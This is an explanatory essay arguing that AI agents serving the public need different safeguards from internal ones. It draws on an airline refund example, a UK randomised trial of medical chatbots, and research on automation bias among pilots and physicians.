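# Why agents that face the public need different safeguards than agents used internally

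## Public-facing and internal agents, and the argument for treating them differently

An AI agent is a system that answers questions and can take actions through connected tools, such as looking up a booking or issuing a refund. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Some organisations give agents to their staff, who read the output and decide what to do with it. Others let customers, patients or citizens use the agent directly. An organisation that moves an agent from staff use to public use has to decide whether its existing safeguards are still enough.

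Suppose an airline uses the same agent both with the public and internally. A passenger with a non-refundable ticket falls ill and writes to ask for her money back. The agent politely replies that the airline refunds such tickets if the passenger sends a doctor's note within thirty days, but the airline has no such rule. This is an invented answer, a fluent but false statement that a model produces when it lacks the fact.

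In the call centre, the reply appears as a draft on a clerk's screen. The clerk has handled this request many times and has the fare rules open in another window. She deletes the sentence about the doctor's note and offers a change of date, which the rules allow. On the airline's website, the same reply goes straight to the passenger. She has never seen the fare rules and trusts the answer because it comes from the airline, so she cancels the ticket, pays for a doctor's note and applies. Three weeks later the airline refuses, and it is too late to change the date. The model, the instructions and the mistake are the same in both cases, and only the reader is different.

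The Dutch airline KLM has used AI both to draft replies for its employees and to answer customers directly. In a pilot announced in September 2016 (KLM, 2016), software trained on more than 60,000 of the airline's questions and answers proposed a reply to each incoming message. An employee checked the reply, adjusted it if necessary and sent it. *KLM Using Artificial Intelligence Within Its Social Media Service* (insideHPC, 2017) reported in December 2017 that the airline was sending automated replies to common questions without employee review. KLM attributed the change to the high volume of questions the system had already handled under staff supervision. That is a reasonable basis for automating easy questions, but the change also removed the person who would have caught a wrong reply. KLM's software only wrote text, so it was simpler than an agent that can issue refunds. Passenger-facing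 AI is now common in the industry. *Delta rolls out AI-powered Concierge to all SkyMiles Members* (Falconer, 2026) reported that the American carrier Delta opened its AI assistant to its whole loyalty programme in August 2026.

Both uses are common outside aviation too. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and found that 52% of the deployed systems mainly served the organisation's own employees and 40% served external customers, while the rest served other software. The sample of 67 systems leans towards the researchers' professional networks, so these figures are a rough guide. In interviews, teams said they deployed internally first because errors there did less harm and human oversight was easier to get.

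### Terms

The *developer* is the company that builds the underlying AI model. The *deployer* is the organisation, such as an airline, a hospital or a tax office, that puts an agent into use. The developer can set conditions on how its customers use the model, but the deployer knows its own rules, such as an airline's fare rules, and chooses who will read the agent's answers.

A *public-facing agent* is one whose output reaches people outside the deployer without an employee reading it first. An *internal agent* is one whose output goes to the deployer's own staff, who decide what to do with it. A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents, catches or repairs harm from an agent's errors or misuse. Restricting the airline's agent to the published fare rules would help prevent the invented refund policy, the clerk catches it by reading the output, and compensating the misled passenger repairs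 some of the damage.

Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* similarly separates the university's own agents by where they act and who receives their output. Its external-facing class covers patients, donors and members of the public. It also includes students, who in most senses belong to the university, so even a fairly simple scheme requires a decision about who counts as external.

### Who types, who reads and who bears the result

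The word "user" can refer to the person who types the request, the person who reads the output first, or the person who gains or loses by what follows. On the airline's website, the passenger fills all three roles. In the call centre, the passenger writes the message and bears most of the consequences, but the clerk reads the draft first.

Whoever types the request determines what information the agent gets. A clerk will state the fare class, for example, but a passenger will probably leave it out. Whoever reads the agent's output first has the best chance to stop an error. Whoever bears the result has the strongest reason to want the error stopped, but is often the least able to stop it. The table shows who fills these roles in the two airline arrangements and in four cases where the definitions are harder to apply.

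| Case | Who types | Who reads first | Who bears the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk receives a draft reply | Passenger | Clerk | Passenger |
| Passenger uses the website | Passenger | Passenger | Passenger |
| Clerk reads the answer aloud unchanged | Clerk | Clerk | Passenger |
| Internal agent emails customers | Employee | Customer | Customer |
| Corporate travel firm queries the airline's agent | Firm's fare expert | Firm's fare expert | Firm and its travellers |
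| Agent draws up cabin crew rosters | Manager | Manager, or the crew | Crew |

### Hard cases

An agent whose answers a clerk reads word for word over the phone is technically internal, because an employee sees the output first. But if the agent invents a fare rule, the passenger is no better protected than she would be on the website. She may be worse off, because hearing the rule from a person makes it more credible. The clerk may know the fare rules well but have too many callers waiting to check the answer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds the developer's customers, contains a standard that this clerk would not meet by reading the answer aloud. For high-risk advice in areas such as law, medicine and personal finance, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the output before delivery and have the authority to change it.

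An agent classed as internal can still produce public-facing output. Consider an agent that takes instructions from staff, runs on the company's own systems, and appears on the organisation chart as a back-office tool, but also emails customers. If nobody reads those emails before they go out, they are public-facing output. The same agent may also write summaries that only staff see, so a single label for the whole agent will mislead, and each type of output needs its own classification. Stanford advises human approval for external communications from any kind of agent, which would have an employee check the emails before customers receive them.

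Business clients are harder to classify. An airline's agent that answers a corporate travel firm's questions is public-facing, because the firm is outside the airline. Yet the firm's fare experts may know the rules as well as the airline's own clerks do, and they lose clients if they get them wrong. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the extra requirements for high-risk uses to consumer-facing output and exempted dealings between businesses. That exemption suits the travel firm but not a self-employed plumber who books through a business account and has no fare expert to ask. Anthropic has since changed the wording. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), a new version took effect on 12 November, and its review requirement depends on whether the advice goes to an individual who might rely on it, or whether the output is used to decide something about a person.

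The roster agent can harm the company's own employees. A manager asks for next month's crew schedule, and the agent produces one that gives a stewardess too little rest between two flights. If the manager reads the roster carefully, the agent is an ordinary internal one. If the roster goes straight to the crew's phones, the crew are in much the same position as the passenger on the website, because they receive a decision they did not ask for and cannot easily check against the rules. Even a manager who checks the roster has less at stake than the person who flies tired. Anthropic lists setting or changing shifts, hours or pay among its high-risk uses, with no exception for a company's own workers.

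Canada's federal directive on automated decisions originally covered services to outside clients but not decisions about federal employees. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* identified this exclusion as a key problem, and the government's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended the directive to hiring, performance management and security screening. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, faced the same difficulty. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who interact with an agent acting for the organisation from people who build an agent into their own work. The first group is mostly external, but it also includes employees who deal with a human resources agent.

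In all four cases, judging an agent's safety by whether it is internal or public-facing gives a wrong or incomplete answer. The arrangements are safe only if someone able and motivated to check the output does so before it can cause harm. The hurried clerk lacks the time or motive to check, while the plumber is motivated but lacks the ability. The Australian Government's AI policy includes a similar test. Under its *Appendix A*, a use falls within the policy if the public may directly interact with, or be significantly affected by, the AI or its outputs "without human review".

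The safeguards an agent needs depend on the stakes of its task as well as on whether a person checks its output. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, even though an officer makes the final decision, but not a chatbot that directs members of the public to government websites. Coverage depends on the effect on a person's rights and interests, and a low-stakes public agent may need less protection than a high-stakes internal one. The argument below therefore compares cases where the same agent does the same task and only the reader differs.

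"Public-facing" and "internal" remain useful words because an employee usually checks an internal agent's output before it leaves the organisation. Employees tend to know the business, have access to its records and expect to answer for what they send out. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes a legal services firm where a librarian compares legislation with the official Gazette and the government printers' records, and a partner tells the team to treat AI output only as a starting point. Gaps in traceability troubled the study's participants most when a document was going outside the firm, where somebody might ask them to justify it. These are people's accounts of their own habits, so they are evidence that checking is a norm, but little evidence of how many errors it catches. When an agent writes to customers directly,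 no employee checks the message first.

### The argument in premises

The case for different safeguards runs as follows.

1. People outside the deployer are less able than its employees to check what the agent tells them.
2. They rely on the answer anyway.
3. The same errors therefore do more harm when outsiders read them, and they last longer before anyone corrects them.
4. The deployer answers to outsiders for that harm.
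5. Anyone can use a public-facing agent, including people who want to manipulate it and people in distress.

Conclusion: the safeguards on a public-facing agent must supply the check that employees gave.

The argument that public-facing agents cause greater harm assumes both that users have trouble checking the answers and that they rely on them. A passenger who could not verify the refund rule but distrusted chatbots would phone the airline and lose ten minutes. A passenger who trusted the chatbot but had the fare rules in front of her might notice the contradiction. Both assumptions are about how people behave, so experiments can test them.

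Errors last longer in public-facing agents because outsiders who do not recognise a mistake do not report it. When the clerk spots the invented refund rule, she can tell whoever maintains the agent, and the airline can fix it that afternoon. The passenger on the website does not know there is anything to report until the airline turns down her claim. Until then, the agent may give the same answer to everyone else who asks.

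The premise about responsibility is legal, whereas the earlier ones are factual. If a clerk acts on a bad draft and the airline loses money, the airline has harmed only itself, but a passenger who loses money by acting on it may claim the money back, as one did successfully against Air Canada in 2024 over its chatbot's advice on bereavement fares. Even with a more accurate agent, a deployer that must answer such claims needs records of what the agent said and a way for the injured person to get the error corrected or obtain compensation.

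Opening an agent to the public adds a risk that would remain even if the agent never made a mistake on its own. An airline selects and trains its clerks and can dismiss them, but it has no such control over visitors to its website. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of the security company Token Security, argued in Information Security Buzz in March 2026 that internal agents work with known data and trusted identities while external ones face untrusted inputs. He sells security products and overstates the contrast, since an internal agent in a call centre also receives the passenger's own message. But there the clerk checks the caller as well as the agent's answer, and can notice someone trying to get into another person's booking or someone who sounds desperate.

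This conclusion does not require a human to review every reply. A baggage allowance copied word for word from a published table needs little further checking. Anthropic waives prior human review, where the law permits, for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. A mistake in such a decision costs the insurer or the state money, so the individual does not need a reviewer's protection. The deployer also cannot simply leave the checking to outsiders. IMDA suggests, among other measures, asking the people who interact with an agent to double-check all the information it provides, but reserves fuller training in agents' common failures for staff who build agents into their work. If outsiders are less able to check, this request gives the work to the people least equipped to do it.

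There are two objections to the argument as a whole. One is that employees do not check much either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people reviewing a log of an agent's steps missed small but impactful errors, and automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it, may affect employees as much as the public. The other is that internal agents can do more damage, because they often hold wide permissions over the organisation's data and systems, and a single wrong action could affect thousands of people who never used the agent.

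## What customers, patients and citizens can check

The passenger could have caught the invented refund rule by comparing it with the airline's fare rules. Several obstacles kept her from doing so, and employees face some of them too.

The customer may not have the text that the answer should be based on. An airline publishes its general conditions, but the detailed fare rules may be in a system that only staff can open. She also cannot see the airline's instructions to the agent, or the logs that would show whether the agent looked up any document before it mentioned a doctor's note, so she can tell that an answer is wrong more easily than she can tell why. The clerk has the fare rules but probably not the instructions or logs, which the technical staff keep.

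Even with the fare rules in front of her, the passenger would need some expertise to use them, such as knowing that her fare class decides which paragraph applies. The clerk learned this in training. But employees are trained for their own field, and a clerk who normally handles lost luggage may understand a refund rule no better than the passenger does.

The passenger also has no other answer to compare with hers, because she asks only once and cannot see what the agent told the person before her. A clerk who gets the same request every day will notice when the agent's draft contradicts yesterday's, but she has less to compare when a request is rare.

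Checking can also take more time than the sum at stake is worth. If the agent overstates a baggage fee by €15 and a passenger would need forty minutes on the phone to find out, it makes sense for her to pay. If a thousand passengers do the same, they lose €15,000 between them. The airline pays the clerk for the time she spends checking, and she can use the correct fee for every later caller. This advantage is smaller if the clerk has a strict quota of calls.

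Finally, the person may face a deadline. The passenger has to cancel before departure, and a parent with a feverish child at night has to decide within the hour. A clerk can put the caller on hold or promise to call back, unless the queue is too long.

Outsiders' one advantage is that they know their own circumstances. A passenger is more likely than a clerk to notice that the agent has the wrong date for her booking. She will find it harder to check answers about rules and expert judgements, which make up much of what people ask an organisation about.

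### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by how easily a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson introduced the distinction between search and experience goods in 1970, and Darby and Karni added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give clothes as an example of a search good, because a buyer can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it.

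Buyers of a credence good cannot judge its quality even after the purchase, or can do so only at great expense. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) lists medical advice, legal advice and several kinds of repair as classic examples. A driver whose mechanic replaces the gearbox can tell that the car runs again, but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) notes that the customer's concern remains even after the repair and payment.

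The literature on experts who know more than their customers is largely about fraud. An agent can invent a refund rule without any fraud being involved, but the customer is no better able to detect an honest mistake than a lie. Some of an agent's answers are easier for customers to check than others.

| Answer | How the reader could discover an error | Type of good |
|---|---|---|
| An opening hour | Looks at the sign or another listing, or finds the door locked | Search, or cheap experience |
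| A refund rule | Reads the terms first, or applies and receives a refusal | Search for the clerk, usually experience for the passenger |
| A triage recommendation (how urgently to seek care, and where) | Gets worse, or sees a doctor who disagrees, but often never finds out | Mostly credence |
| A benefits entitlement | Claims and receives a refusal, but may never find out if told not to claim | Experience or credence |

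The clerk can judge the refund rule more easily than the passenger can, and a benefits officer with the regulations at hand has a similar advantage over a claimant. Triage advice is harder for everyone to judge. A patient who follows advice to rest and recovers can't tell whether the advice was sound or lucky, and a nurse who reads it without examining the patient may not know either.

Citizens are also less likely to discover an agent's mistake when it stops them from applying for a benefit. If an agent wrongly tells a citizen that she qualifies, her application will expose the mistake. But if it wrongly tells her that she does not qualify, she never applies, so she never receives a refusal that might prompt her to complain. An organisation that judges its agent by the number of complaints will therefore undercount the errors that cost people money they were owed.

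### The Oxford trial

Medical advice is a good test of premise 1 because many people already get it from chatbots without a clinician present. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

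In February 2026 *Nature Medicine* published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial of this kind of use. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors had written ten scenarios of illness at home and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema, a sign of bleeding around the brain. Others dealt with gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold. Four more doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

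Participants imagined themselves as the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

Three of the four groups used a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

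When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users were right, about 47% of the control group would have been right.

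The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and the people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the people using the models. Overall, people chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

In the trial, people who used chatbots understood their condition less well than the control group, but they were no more likely to choose the wrong action. Rebecca Payne, the GP who led its medical side, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous, which goes somewhat further than these results.

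### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for the conditions that the models had mentioned. At least one relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, compared with 94.9% when the models worked alone. So about a quarter of cases went wrong before the participant had seen a correct suggestion. In roughly another third, the model mentioned the correct condition but the participant left it out of their final answer.

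Part of the early loss occurred because people left out facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only partial information. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made errors. In two of the 30 conversations, they focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia".

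Two participants given the headache scenario wrote almost the same message to GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues cite this as an example of the model's inconsistency. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, puts more weight on the missing detail and points out that doctors, lawyers and plumbers all learn which questions to ask a member of the public. Both readings are fair. The sudden onset matters medically, but the model should have asked a question when told of a terrible headache and a stiff neck. Neither participant could see the other's conversation, so neither could tell how much the advice depended on mentioning the sudden onset.

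Users may also leave out a fact the model needs, and checking the reply may not reveal the omission. The person in the dark room could have read the reply carefully and still not known that the model lacked something. Employees also reduce this problem because they know what the answer depends on. A nurse, for example, would ask when the headache started.

The later loss occurred because participants failed to check the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' own judgement added less than five percentage points.

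Some participants used poor cues to decide what to believe. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful. One seems to have deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later. Another, given a scenario about kidney pain, steered Llama 3 away from a misreading and reached the right conclusion. Laypeople can catch errors, but in this trial they did not do so often enough to do much better than chance with the model's suggestions.

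The layout of an answer can make it harder for a user to decide what to do. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who writes only that she feels dizzy. The chatbot should ask her a question, and it does, but only at the end of a long reply, where a dizzy person may miss it. An employee who knew the subject could cut the reply down to that question before sending it.

### What the trial can and cannot say about employees

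Premise 1 compares outsiders with employees, but the Oxford trial measured how well laypeople did and had no group of employees. It therefore does not show how much better a nurse or a trained call handler would have done with the same chatbot.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) made a more direct comparison by asking ten laypeople and five physicians to rate chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the better chatbots from the worse ones, while the laypeople rated them all favourably. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. With Google's Gemini, however, laypeople placed more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate. The groups were very small, but the result fits the premise that laypeople are less able than experts to judge such answers. *Large language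 models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians also accept some wrong advice.

The participants in the Oxford trial were not ill. They had less reason to be careful than real patients, and they were describing symptoms they had read about rather than felt. But they also had a written summary to draw on and were not in pain or afraid. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

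It is also unclear how far the result applies to other kinds of advice. Patients struggle to check medical advice mainly because they lack expertise, which reading the NHS website does not give them. A passenger asking about a simple refund rule mainly lacks access to the rule, and might check the answer almost as well as the clerk if the relevant paragraph appeared next to it. Benefits rules probably fall between the two, because they are often public but difficult to apply.

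### Why tests without people missed the problem

An organisation that tests an agent without human users may not discover such failures before opening it to the public. Bean and colleagues tried two common methods of this kind, and neither predicted how well people would do.

The researchers first gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually reached the passing mark of about 60%. But in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered that scenario correctly. Exam questions include the relevant facts and require only one answer, so they don't test either of the steps where the conversations failed.

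The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge and consult each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. The simulated scores for naming conditions had no relationship to the human scores, so the researchers could not use them to predict which scenarios would give people trouble.

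A deployer that tests its agent only with exam questions or simulated customers may therefore be measuring roughly the results an expert could get from it. That may be a fair estimate for an internal agent with expert users, but it is probably too optimistic for a public-facing one.

### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have released much stronger models since. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users will benefit. The models already scored 94.9% on their own at naming conditions, so more medical knowledge could add little there, and a newer model would have to communicate better with users to improve their results. The models scored only 56.3% on their own at choosing a course of action, so better medical judgement could help directly with that task.

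It is still unclear whether the gap has narrowed, because most of the newer studies don't measure it. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that the evidence on symptom assessment and self-care consisted mainly of people's own reports, supplemented by tests of the chatbots' output. Few researchers had observed what people did with the advice.

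*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of people with real symptoms, is the closest successor to the Oxford trial in scale and design. It randomly assigned 13,917 American users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots. One, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user, asking either the questions doctors learn to ask or questions the model chose. For 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the researchers checked whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's five suggestions.

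The interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Those that followed the doctors' questions included the reported diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that an agent can recover many of the facts that people leave out. The people who finished may have been unusually patient, though, since only 13,917 of the 40,000 people who enrolled completed a conversation.

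Until recently, chatbots seldom asked users for context. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a Google experiment in which an ordinary chatbot asked no question in 90.1% of its first replies, compared with 4.2% for a version designed to seek context. People found the questioning version more helpful. Breda and colleagues wrote in 2026 that all the major consumer chatbots still let the user direct the conversation.

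Better interviewing does not solve the problem of choosing among suggestions. Breda and colleagues counted a case as a success if the right diagnosis was anywhere in a list of five and did not test whether the participant could pick it out. In the Oxford trial, people choosing from lists less than half as long did little better than chance.

In the same study, clinicians who read the conversations and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses were less accurate than the chatbot, so an expert reader may not always be able to supply the missing check. Breda and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the clinicians could not question or examine the patient. An employee with medical expertise who reviews an agent's medical advice from a transcript alone is in much the same position.

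Newer products still make serious mistakes. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the message mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms. A patient could easily mention this without realising that it would affect the advice. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues in response that some of the failures found in such tests result from how the tests are set up. Neither study involved lay users, so they don't show how patients would fare.

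Other recent studies did involve volunteers or patients, but relied on professionals to judge or supervise the conversations. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), AI systems interviewed 101 volunteers about their mental health, and two psychologists assessed the transcripts. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's system AMIE took medical histories from patients at a primary care clinic and suggested possible diagnoses to them. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors.

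According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched all of AMIE's conversations. They never had to stop one for safety reasons, but they corrected or added to up to six. People who use a chatbot at home don't have an expert reading along, as these patients did.

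## Automation bias, and whether employees resist it better

Participants in the Oxford trial did little better than chance when they chose among a chatbot's suggestions. An airline that puts a clerk between its agent and the passenger assumes the clerk will be more sceptical than the passenger would be. Psychologists studying automation bias have tested that assumption since the 1990s, mostly with pilots and doctors.

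Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice when other available information contradicts it. The clerk makes one if she sends the invented rule about the doctor's note while the fare rules are open in the next window. An omission error is overlooking a problem the system did not flag. Suppose the passenger's message also mentions her son, who is on a separate booking, but the agent's draft deals only with her ticket. A clerk who reads only the draft will leave the boy booked on a flight his mother isn't taking. On the website, the passenger would probably notice that omission herself.

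### The cockpit experiments

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in work for NASA, as computers were taking over navigation and fault detection in airliners. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

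The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these recommendations, and only one student followed none. The aid still improved overall performance, from 83.68 correct responses out of 100 among students who worked alone to 88.67 among those who had it.

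The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. People can evidently doubt a system without checking it, so an employee who says she is wary of AI may still send what it drafts.

Employees also answer for their work, but the evidence is mixed on whether this makes people more careful. *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), a study of AI in personnel selection, summarises earlier flight simulations by Skitka's group in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in *Automation Bias*, accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did better, though the researchers found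 this only after the fact, and such pilots may simply be more conscientious in general.

Two-person crews in the simulations were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, but participants did better when the researchers explained the bias and encouraged them to verify. Warnings also helped in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment with hiring dashboards. People who were told that the AI could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and those who checked more thoroughly decided more accurately. Stressing their responsibility made no significant difference. An airline may therefore get more checking from its clerks by showing them answers the AI invented last week than by writing "you are responsible for every reply" into their instructions.

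Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the research with a focus on healthcare. Most studies showed that decision aids improved performance overall, but the studies often overlooked the new errors the aids introduced. The aids in both reviews were far simpler than a language model, which can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and varies with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

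### Dermatologists and their citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a recent study by Tirtha Chanda and colleagues, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They marked whether each passage supported the assistant's answer, and could then change their own answer.

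Over the 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the assistant's answers, they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians improved and only one got worse, so a hospital that looked only at average accuracy would have good reason to adopt the assistant.

The physicians' value as checkers shows only when the assistant was wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the assistant then offered a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 64.6% of these cases and gave up a correct answer in about one in three. This is easy to miss in an overall tally, because the 23 spoiled answers make up only 3% of all decisions.

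Physicians were much more likely to adopt the assistant's answer, right or wrong, when they thought its citations supported it. When the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92.0%) if they judged that no cited passage supported the assistant's, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they judged that at least one did. Physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to the assistant's right one in 76.9% of cases when they saw support for it and in 34.0% when they did not.

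The groups contained 25 and 23 decisions, so a single decision changes either percentage by about four points. The 95% confidence intervals run from 79.2% to 100% and from 17.2% to 52.6%, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomise how well the citations supported the answers. The physicians judged this themselves after seeing the assistant's answer. A physician who was already coming round to the answer may have read its source more generously, in which case the citation was not the main reason she changed her mind.

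Chanda and colleagues do not describe this as "indiscriminate deference". Physicians who deferred to everything would have kept almost none of their right answers, and these kept most of them. They also had good reason to pay attention to the citations, because the assistant was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most raters saw support, compared with 65.8% where they did not. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. For example, an airline's agent could cite the real paragraph on refunds for a rule about doctors' notes that the paragraph never mentions, and a clerk who glanced at the heading would be reassured.

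It is hard to say whether a clerk would do better or worse than these physicians. The physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing the assistant's, and then assess every source. A clerk normally sees the draft first and need not open the fare rules. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, describes a study in which people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were more likely to go along with its mistakes. But the dermatologists could not consult a colleague or a textbook, and no patient depended on their answers.

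### Physicians trained to expect mistakes

If employees fail to check a model's output because they don't understand how language models go wrong, training should help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians. They had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

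Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half the physicians and inserted deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. The recommendations were optional, but about 70% of the physicians in both groups used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

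Three doctors who did not know each physician's group scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average and those with the flawed ones 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physician's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

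These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the second group contained no planted error. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, only that a large problem remained afterward.

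A little knowledge of AI may even worsen automation bias. Romeo and Conti describe research by Horowitz and Kahn in which people with minimal knowledge of AI tended to avoid it, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and people with extensive knowledge struck the best balance. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the moderate group's overreliance to overconfidence. Most employees who have taken a short company course would presumably belong to that group.

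### How much experience helps

Several experiments compare more and less experienced professionals on the same task. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the researchers first built trust by giving correct suggestions for the first ten images, then gave wrong ones for 12 of the next 40. Romeo and Conti report a similar comparison by Bond and colleagues, in which 15 cardiology fellows, training as heart specialists, and 15 other physicians interpreted heart tracings with automated diagnoses.

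| Readers | Accuracy when the advice was not wrong | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Physicians outside cardiology | 86.4% | 27.4% |
| Cardiology fellows | 84.9% | 41.7% |

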